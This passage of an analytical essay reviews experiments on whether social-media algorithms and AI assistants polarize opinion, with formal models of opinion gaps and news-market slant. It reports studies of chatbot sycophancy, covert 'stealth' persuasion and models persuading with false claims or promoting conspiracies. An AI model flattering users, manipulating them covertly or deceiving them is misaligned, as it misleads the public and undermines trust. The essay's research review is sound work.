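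The objection therefore weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm filters out misinformation, but does not show the opposite. It bears less directly on polarization. If the emergency measures made the usual feed calmer, they may have removed some content that would have polarized people, and a comparison with the ordinary algorithm might have produced a different result.

Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original authors said their overall conclusions stand. They replied that their results apply only to the algorithm Facebook used at the time, and that their paper had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the measures, while Wagner recalled that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

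The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because both of its groups had the ranked feed, so the emergency measures affected both. But the measures could still have hidden an effect that would appear in normal times.

### YouTube with and without the user's choices

A person who watches many partisan videos may be following YouTube's recommendations or their own taste. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They had bots watch the same videos as real users. Some bots then kept copying the user, while others clicked only on what YouTube recommended. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users did, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan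 history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos.

So people's own choices were more partisan than YouTube's suggestions, as they were on Google. The result covers only YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, not the earlier years, when complaints about it were loudest. Automated accounts also can't show whether watching the videos changes anyone's mind.

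*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) tested whether slanted recommendations change people's political opinions, in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people in total. In the main design, participants saw an opening video on a YouTube-like site and then chose each next video from four suggestions, up to five videos in total. Some people got a slanted list, with three suggestions from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other side. Others got two from each side. The slanted lists had little effect on people's political opinions.

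The two kinds of list may not have led to very different viewing. With the slanted lists, someone who picked at random would watch only about half a video more from the opening video's side than with the other kind, because a single pick from the other side reverses the slant of the next list. Someone determined to watch one side could do so with either kind. The experiment is good evidence that one evening's recommendations do not radicalise people, but it is a weak test of what months of recommendations do.

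### Two experiments on X

Piccardi and colleagues varied how many hostile posts people saw to test whether such posts polarize them. Over ten days in the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans used X with a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes.

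After three days with no changes, the researchers pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones at random points in the feed for others. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed. At the end, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer hostile posts and 2.5 degrees cooler when they saw more. The 95% confidence intervals were wide (0.2 to 4.1 degrees of warming and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees of cooling), so the true effects could be very small or about twice the estimates. The two experiments support each other, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers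 wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, but this doesn't mean that a week of treatment undid three years of that rise. They surveyed participants the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. Emotions changed only briefly. In surveys inside the feed, people were about five points less angry on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts and about five points angrier when they saw more, but neither change appeared in the final survey.

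In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm as X had built it. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with people who kept their original feed.

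| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every change in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. A small sample cannot explain the missing effect, because three times as many people took part in the test of switching the algorithm off.

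The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed more posts from political activists (27% of posts instead of 21%) and far fewer from news organisations (11% instead of 27%). It also showed more conservative posts, while liberal ones hardly increased. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. Even their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than they would have otherwise. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts they found through it.

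Another possibility is that people who had switched to a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm than people who had kept the default. The result held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for personality.

They found no effect on party loyalty or on feelings towards the parties, and describe the outcome as a shift to the right without polarization. But the algorithm may have polarized opinions, because Republicans and independents seem to have shifted right while Democrats barely moved. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

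### Why the results differ

A ten-day experiment on X changed people's feelings towards the other party, while three-month experiments on Facebook did not, so duration does not explain the different results. Longer experiments might still reveal effects that take years to build up.

The size of the Meta experiments isn't the reason either. Piccardi and colleagues found a change of two degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation on such a scale can't be more than about 50, so the change was at least 0.04 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues expected their sample to detect effects on feelings as small as about 0.02 standard deviations. If pushing down like-minded sources had as large an effect as pushing down hostile posts, Nyhan and colleagues would probably have seen it.

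A better explanation is that the experiments removed different amounts of political material. Politics made up about 7% of what the median American user saw on Facebook, but 32% of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X. Piccardi and colleagues defined politics broadly and excluded people who saw hardly any political posts. Nyhan and colleagues removed about 51 like-minded posts a day from the average Facebook feed. If politics made up the same 7% of those, only three or four were political, and the number of uncivil posts fell by little more than one a day. Most of the removed posts were probably family news and other material unlikely to polarize anyone. Piccardi and colleagues removed roughly 15 hostile political posts a day.

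Adding about four hostile posts a day on X had as large an effect as removing 15, so the amount of hostile material cannot be the whole explanation, though the wide margins of error may account for the similar effects. The result would also fit a suggestion by Nyhan and colleagues that increasing partisan content could worsen polarization more than reducing it would help. For ethical reasons, they tested only a reduction.

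Gauthier and colleagues suggest that their result explains the null results of the Meta experiments. The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram switched an algorithm off, and doing the same on X had no effect on attitudes. None of the Meta experiments switched an algorithm on for people who had been living without one. The explanation fits the data well, but it doesn't establish that switching on Facebook's algorithm would have had any effect. X's algorithm promoted activists and conservative posts in 2023, and Facebook's may not have done anything similar in 2020.

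The experiments also measured different things. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more easily than party identity. Many people have no settled view on a criminal investigation that began last month, but they may have disliked the other party for decades. Yet a feed can change feelings towards the other party, as Piccardi and colleagues found when they targeted hostile posts directly. X's own algorithm may not have changed the number of such posts enough to have that effect.

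What people accept as fact is the outcome closest to shared public understanding, and the evidence mostly shows no effect on it from recommendation algorithms. The Meta experiments measured political knowledge and belief in false claims, and changing the ranking or the mix of sources affected neither. The X experiments measured feelings and opinions. A feed that changed people's view of Zelensky may also have changed what they thought was happening in Ukraine, but nobody tested this.

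Platforms' algorithms lean in different directions. X's favoured conservative posts. Audits with automated accounts found a Republican skew on TikTok during the 2024 US elections (*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*) and a left-wing lean on YouTube (*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*). These audits did not measure whether the recommendations changed what viewers thought. Recommendation algorithms are a closer parallel to competing AI assistants than search was, because people on different platforms could get different slants even if no platform tailored its slant to them. A platform's lean need not come from its current owner. Gauthier and colleagues cite research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

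### What experiments on individuals cannot show

The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X changed the feeds of only a tiny share of users. The feeds of participants' friends, and of journalists and politicians, did not change. In the chronological-feed experiment, for example, participants still saw posts by friends who had been reacting to an algorithmic feed. If Facebook's algorithm had made the whole country angrier, both the participants with changed feeds and the comparison group would have become angrier, and there could still have been no difference between them.

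A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a feed raises each user's hostility directly by an amount d, and that each person also takes on a fraction s of any rise in the average hostility around them. An experiment that changes a few people's feeds measures only d, because the average barely moves. If everyone's feed changes, the average rise H must satisfy H = d + sH, which gives:

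H = d ÷ (1 − s)

The effect on society is twice what the experiment measured if s is 0.5 and ten times what it measured if s is 0.9, but no one has a good estimate of s.

In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, estimates how much larger social media's effect on society is than the effect measured in experiments. The Meta experiments changed hostility between the parties by less than 0.03 standard deviations, while that hostility has risen by 1.1 standard deviations over the past 40 years. Cunningham allows for the influence of friends and family, the years of exposure before 2020, and Facebook's cuts to partisan content before the study. His rough guess is that the effect on society is 10 to 20 times what the experiments would measure.

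He concludes that the results are compatible with social media having caused the entire rise, but his own figures would explain just over half of it. Twenty times 0.03 is 0.6, and the rise was 1.1, so explaining all of it would take a factor of about 37. Even half would be an enormous effect, though, and the experiments cannot exclude it.

Cunningham has other reasons to doubt that social media caused most of the rise. Hostility between American parties had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Partisan argument also spreads through cable television and talk radio, and other countries that use the same platforms have not seen a similar increase. These comparisons are less rigorous than experiments because the groups and periods differ in many ways, but they provide evidence about society as a whole.

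Asking people to leave a platform is a stronger test than changing its ranking, though it still changes only individuals' exposure. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In the Meta project, people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Trump slightly, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation removes friends, groups and news along with the algorithm, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

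To measure the effect on a society, a platform would have to change the feeds of whole towns or regions, chosen at random, and leave others alone, so that friends and local media were affected together. Research on AI assistants has the same limit. The experiments in which chatbots changed people's trust in headlines lasted a single session and did not change the answers that participants' friends, newspapers or representatives got from AI.

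## Do several differing assistants serve public understanding better than one?

In early 2026, several writers argued that AI assistants would draw people's beliefs closer together and undo some of the division they blame on social media. If they are right, a single assistant that everyone used might do this best, and differences between assistants would weaken the effect. A much older argument is that a public with only one account of events cannot discover that the account is wrong. Economists who study the news business worry that competing companies will each tell customers what they already believe.

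### The case for convergence

In *Pro-social media*, Dylan Matthews sorts communication technologies by whether they make a population's views of reality diverge or converge. He argues that the printing press made them diverge because it let people compare texts that a 12th-century monk could never have read side by side. His main example of a technology that made them converge is American network television from the 1950s to the 1990s. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts. The networks competed for the same broad audience and relied heavily on official sources, so viewers heard much the same account whichever they chose.

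Matthews expects language models to work like network television, because companies train them on similar text and a model treats everyone alike until a user gives it context. His example is the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis in January 2026. Elon Musk wrote on X that Good had tried to run people over. Musk's chatbot, Grok, told users who asked about the video that she had not, and Matthews reports similar answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini.

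In a March 2026 essay quoted at length in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence from experts to the general public and that language models will move some of it back, so people would converge towards expert opinion. He expects this largely because a company that sells expert-level intelligence will lose customers, and may face lawsuits, if its product gives out partisan or false information. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) adds that law firms will not pay for a model that misstates case law, and that it is hard to build a model that is careful in professional work but careless about politics. People may also find it easier to admit a mistake to a patient chatbot in private than to another person in public.

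The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* is mainly about concentration. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users, only a handful of companies compete with it, and researchers move among the companies. Newspapers and academic publishers supply an outsized share of the training text. On this view, a model's mistakes will usually lean towards mainstream opinion.

Vox cites the study of fact-checks on X as evidence that assistants converge, but the two assistants in that study agreed on barely more than half of the posts. Most models take similar left-of-centre positions in political tests, which is better evidence of convergence.

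In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times article from March 2026, Burn-Murdoch tried to measure how chatbots shift users' political views. He had language models play users and discuss 61 topics from a large US election survey with several chatbots, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya. On average, Grok moved the simulated users towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left. All four moved simulated users at either extreme towards the middle.

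These changes in opinion were calculated, not measured in real people. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), says that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of their original opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's. By that rule, someone at 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 who talks to a chatbot at 60 ends up at 84. Hardliners will always move toward the center if the chatbot is less extreme than they are. The exercise is therefore evidence about where the chatbots stand, but not about how people respond to them.

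Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. That seems unfair, since Burn-Murdoch reports the same pattern when the chatbots knew a user's politics. Short simulated conversations could still miss a tendency that builds up over months.

### The supporters' own doubts

Matthews is most concerned about sycophancy. He suspects that serious cases are rare and require a long history with one user, and that the prospect of damages will push companies to fix the problem, but he admits he doesn't know. Vox adds that a company struggling to sell its models to businesses might instead make money from users' attention, as social networks do, which would make flattery profitable.

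Network television also shows that news sources that converge can give the public a shared account of events while keeping an important argument out of it. In 1961, the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South. Matthews notes that saying the same thing on air was acceptable a few years later.

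Williams is also cautious. Hvylya reports that he calls his thesis highly speculative and accepts that experts can be wrong and that relying on them could leave the public with fewer ideas to choose from. He compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, in which specialists would establish the facts and explain them to citizens and officials. But expert opinion can be biased, and Hvylya notes that Williams also values democratic debate.

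Another objection concerns who controls the common account. Roper argues that a few technology companies would replace the old media owners as gatekeepers and would have even less interest in challenging the powerful. Google, for instance, has begun testing a feature that rewrites publishers' headlines. Chatbots also take readers and revenue from the news organisations whose reporting they summarise, so a successful assistant could weaken the sources that made it reliable.

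### Why a public might need disagreement

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of disagreement, gives several reasons not to silence an unpopular opinion. The opinion may be true, and anyone who suppresses it is claiming to be infallible. It may contain part of the truth that the accepted view leaves out. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it will hold the accepted view as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it.

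Mill worried about social pressure as well as censorship. Assistants that all give the expert view do not silence anyone, but a view that no assistant mentions may never reach most people. Mill would probably not have been satisfied with an assistant that summarises both sides. He thought people should hear arguments from those who believe them, because an opponent's summary tends to be weak.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed that early agreement can keep even honest and rational inquirers from correcting a mistake. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he simulated researchers choosing between a familiar method and a new one that might be better or worse. In each round, the researchers use whichever method they think is better, then update their beliefs based on their own results and their contacts' results. Anyone who uses the familiar method learns nothing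 about the new one. If early bad luck convinces everyone that the new method is worse, nobody tries it again and the mistake becomes permanent.

A simplified example shows why more communication can make this more likely. Suppose a standard treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one for 60%. Five hospitals each try the new treatment on ten patients and drop it if fewer than half recover.

| | All five hospitals drop the better treatment |
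|---|---|
| They pool their results and follow the total | 6% |
| Each follows only its own results | about 0.01% |

Results pooled from fifty patients are less likely to mislead any particular hospital than results from its own ten, but if the pooled results are misleading, every hospital drops the better treatment. If hospitals follow only their own results, each has about a 17% chance of dropping it, but at least one will almost certainly keep using it and eventually have enough data to persuade the others. In the meantime, there is a 60% chance that at least one hospital goes back to the worse treatment.

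In a later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman applied the idea to stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up on bacteria as a cause. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was responsible for many ulcers. An assistant that accurately reported the expert consensus of 1975 would have given everyone the same wrong answer.

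Diversity has to be temporary to help, hence the word "transient" in Zollman's title. Researchers who never change their minds also fail, because they keep disagreeing after the evidence is in. Limiting communication doesn't always help either. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, found that it helps mainly when the problem is hard, for example because the two methods are nearly equal or the samples are small. On easier problems, sharing everything works well.

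The researchers Zollman describes produce new evidence, whereas someone who asks an assistant about ulcers usually does not. The danger of early agreement is therefore greatest when doctors, scientists and journalists use assistants to decide what is worth investigating. The assistants also need to differ in the evidence they use or in how they weigh it. If two assistants differ only because one company told its model to distrust the media, their disagreement is unlikely to help anyone find a cure. Five assistants that share many of their errors also don't provide five independent lines of inquiry.

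One assistant could provide some of the same benefit by reporting minority views and the evidence for them. The number of assistants would then matter less, provided the company behind the dominant one could be trusted to choose those views fairly.

### Competition that confirms what customers believe

Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer modelled the opposite danger in *The Market for News* (2005). They assumed that readers dislike slanted reporting but also dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. In simplified form:

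reader's dissatisfaction = a × (report − truth)² + b × (report − belief)²

Here *a* is how much readers mind slant, and *b* is how much they mind contradiction. The report that pleases a reader most is a weighted average of the two:

best report = (a × truth + b × belief) ÷ (a + b)

If food prices rose by 2%, a reader believes they rose by 10%, and *a* and *b* are equal, the most pleasing report is 6%.

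When all readers hold the same belief, competition does not remove this slant, because every newspaper caters to the same prejudice. When readers' beliefs lie on both sides of the truth, a single newspaper that wants to sell to everyone stays near the middle. Two competing newspapers divide the market, and each slants further than its most committed readers would like, because a paper can charge more when it differs more from its rival. A conscientious reader who buys both can get close to the truth, since they slant in opposite directions.

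It is uncertain how well this describes assistants. The commercial argument that Williams and Vox make implies that *a* is large, because people who use an assistant for work need correct answers. Companies also have trouble giving an assistant the slant they want. Gab's Arya, for example, has given left-leaning answers. But some companies are still trying to build slanted assistants. Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that newer models on conservative social media sites were dividing the market, although they performed unevenly.

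Assistants differ from newspapers in another way that weakens the case for having just one. A newspaper prints the same edition for all its readers, which is why Mullainathan and Shleifer's monopolist has to stay near the middle. An assistant can give each user a different answer, so a monopoly that wanted to please everybody could confirm each user's beliefs, even with no competitor pushing it to.

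### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Cable news is a good test of the fear of fragmentation because its audiences have already divided. According to CJR (2022), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla selected about 800 registered voters who watched at least 500 minutes of the conservative channel Fox News a month and less than 30 minutes of its rival CNN. The group was 92% Republican and reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week. In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead and quizzed them regularly on what they had seen. Those participants averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week.

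PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* reports that after a month, these viewers had learned a substantial amount about the topics CNN covered, and their attitudes on them had become more moderate. Some theories of motivated reasoning predict instead that partisans who hear unwelcome news will hold their views more firmly.

The result supports part of the case against fragmentation. People who rely on different sources can end up knowing different things, and the source is at least part of the cause, since Broockman and Kalla chose at random who would switch sources. In a *Priority Theme Spotlight* interview with Picot, they attribute this to "partisan coverage filtering", in which a network reports or ignores information depending on whether that information helps its side. As a result, a viewer who sees only one network may never learn that a story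 exists.

An assistant has less opportunity to filter in this way, because the user chooses the subject. It can still leave facts out of its answer, but the user is free to ask about them.

The experiment also offers encouraging evidence that people are willing to learn from a source they would not have chosen, but getting them to use it is an obstacle. Broockman's participants had to be paid, and PolitiFact reports that he told an audience that partisan media have power partly because their viewers do not want alternatives. Democrats and Republicans already mostly use the same assistants. To divide the public as Fox and CNN do, assistants would have to differ about as much as the two channels and attract audiences nearly as separate.

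### When do differing assistants widen a gap?

A small model can make those two conditions more precise. Suppose two political groups' average opinions on a question differ by *G* points on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person uses one of two assistants, whose answers differ by *D* points, and moves a fraction *k* of the way from their own opinion to their assistant's answer. The group with the higher average is more likely to use the assistant with the higher answer. The share of that group using that assistant exceeds the other group's share by *s*, which is 0 if both groups choose alike and 1 if everyone in one group uses one assistant and everyone in the other group uses the other.

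Each group keeps a fraction 1 − *k* of its original opinion, which shrinks the gap to (1 − *k*)*G*. The groups also take on a fraction *k* of the answers they receive, and those answers differ on average by *sD*. So:

new gap = (1 − k)G + ksD

If the groups start 30 points apart and people move a tenth of the way (*k* = 0.1), the results are as follows.

| Situation | s | D | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
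| Everyone gets the same answer | any | 0 | 27.0 |
| Slight sorting, moderate difference | 0.2 | 20 | 27.4 |
| Complete sorting, moderate difference | 1 | 20 | 29.0 |
| Complete sorting, large difference | 1 | 40 | 31.0 |

Two assistants that differ by 20 points bring the groups closer together, even if each group uses only its own assistant. The change in the gap is *k*(*sD* − *G*), so the gap widens only if *sD* is greater than *G*. Because *s* cannot exceed 1, this requires the assistants to be further apart than the groups. The assistants' persuasiveness affects the size of the change but not its direction.

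If there is any sorting, differing assistants leave a larger gap than a single shared assistant does. The increase is *ksD*, which is only 0.4 points in the second row.

The evidence on sorting suggests that most people's situation resembles the second row or is even milder. In the market-research survey described earlier, the two parties differed by only five percentage points in their use of ChatGPT. If everyone else used a single rival, *s* would be 0.05, and the two assistants would have to be 20 times as far apart as the parties to widen the gap. Sorting was much stronger when liberals and conservatives chose between two openly partisan chatbots (*s* = 0.53), but even then the chatbots would have to differ by almost twice as much as the two groups did to widen the gap.

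Differing assistants can widen the gap between groups much more easily on questions where the groups hardly disagree yet. If the groups start 2 points apart, slight sorting and a 20-point difference between assistants widen the gap to 2.2 points. If there is no gap to start with, any amount of sorting combined with any difference between assistants creates one. Differing assistants are therefore more likely to divide people on a new subject, such as an unfamiliar disease or a little-known foreign leader, than on abortion or gun control. Models also tend to disagree more about breaking news than about claims that fact-checkers have already covered.

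### How far does a conversation move people?

The value of *k* depends on the assistant's objective. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested models instructed to persuade people to support a policy by supplying information. British participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Relative to a control group that chatted about something non-political, the models changed opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

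In September 2026, the researchers surveyed the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

If a typical participant began at 50 and the AI argued for complete agreement, at 100, these figures imply that *k* was roughly 0.26 right after the conversation and, months later, roughly 0.04. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found slower fading over a shorter period, with 36% to 42% of the effect remaining after a month.

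Everyday assistants rarely spend 14 minutes arguing for a policy. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and the rest used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

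Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. In standard deviations, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, a ratio of about eleven to one. The open conversation came last, so its effect probably had less time to fade. The covert effect may also have been small because people seldom discussed the policy, not because they resisted the arguments. This distinction matters little for predicting how assistants affect public opinion, because people who rarely discuss a policy with their real assistants will be just as hard to influence.

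This fits other observers' views. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no real-world sign of the powerful persuasion found in studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, expects it to be hard to turn this persuasive ability into influence.

Still, *k* is probably not zero when an assistant isn't trying to persuade anyone. *AI’s hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) reports a Yale study in which popular chatbots answered simple questions with summaries of historical events, and the summaries shifted readers' social and political opinions. This happened even when the information was accurate, though Dolan (2026) describes the shifts as subtle.

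With a lasting *k* of 0.04, a single shared assistant would reduce a 30-point gap to 28.8, while completely separate assistants 40 points apart would raise it to 30.4. Both effects are small, but repeated conversations might add up to more, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not test. If each conversation moved people by the same fraction and the effects never faded, the gap would eventually approach *sD* regardless of its starting size. In practice, opinions drift back, and people also hear from friends, newspapers and politicians.

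An assistant designed to bring people together might do more. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) used chatbots to persuade representative samples of Americans. In one experiment, this reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. The result is better evidence of what a deliberate campaign could achieve than of the side effects of ordinary use.

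### What the gap model leaves out

In the model, an assistant gives both groups the same answer, but a sycophantic one would move its answer towards the user's view. If it moves a fraction *c* of the way, the effect is the same as replacing *k* with *k*(1 − *c*). With *c* at 0.5, the gap in the second row of the earlier table falls to 28.7 instead of 27.4, so the groups still converge, but more slowly.

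An assistant that agrees with its users would push the groups apart only if it took them beyond what they already believe or made them more certain of it. The first happens in the delusional spirals that worry Matthews. On the second, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, offers some reassurance about GPT-4, but it does not show what months of agreement from a newer assistant would do.

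In the model, *k* is also the same for everyone. If people moved towards an assistant only when they liked its answer, the views of two groups using the same assistant could still diverge. The experiments with slanted chatbots found little sign of this, except for true headlines that favoured the other side.

People in the model form opinions alone, but an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that people develop their political preferences through families, social groups and organisations rather than private reflection. A group could persuade a member to drop an opinion they got from an assistant, or it could pass that opinion on. Experiments that change one person's feed or chatbot don't measure either effect.

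### Converging on a mistake

A smaller gap may not be an improvement, because people can also be persuaded of false things. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion depended on how many factual claims the AI made, and that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner gave them false information.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. When the models were allowed to lie, arguments against the theories had no consistent advantage in how much they changed beliefs on average, although they produced more of the large changes. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at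 promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. So whether people converge on something true depends heavily on how companies design their models.

In the gap model, a second assistant can bring the average belief closer to the truth without changing the gap between groups. Suppose the right answer to a question is 50, two groups average 35 and 65, and *k* is 0.1. If everyone uses an assistant that wrongly answers 80, the gap narrows from 30 to 27, but the average belief moves from 50 to 53. If half of each group instead used a second assistant that answered 50, there would be no sorting, so the gap would still be 27, but the average would be 51.5.

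Adding assistants makes it less likely that the whole public will move towards the same error. It does not make the average belief more accurate unless the new assistants are better, because otherwise they are as likely to be wrong as the existing ones. The more mistakes the assistants share, the less protection this gives, but it has little downside as long as people do not choose their assistants by political party. When two assistants visibly disagree, journalists, researchers and unusually careful users also have a reason to check which answer is right.
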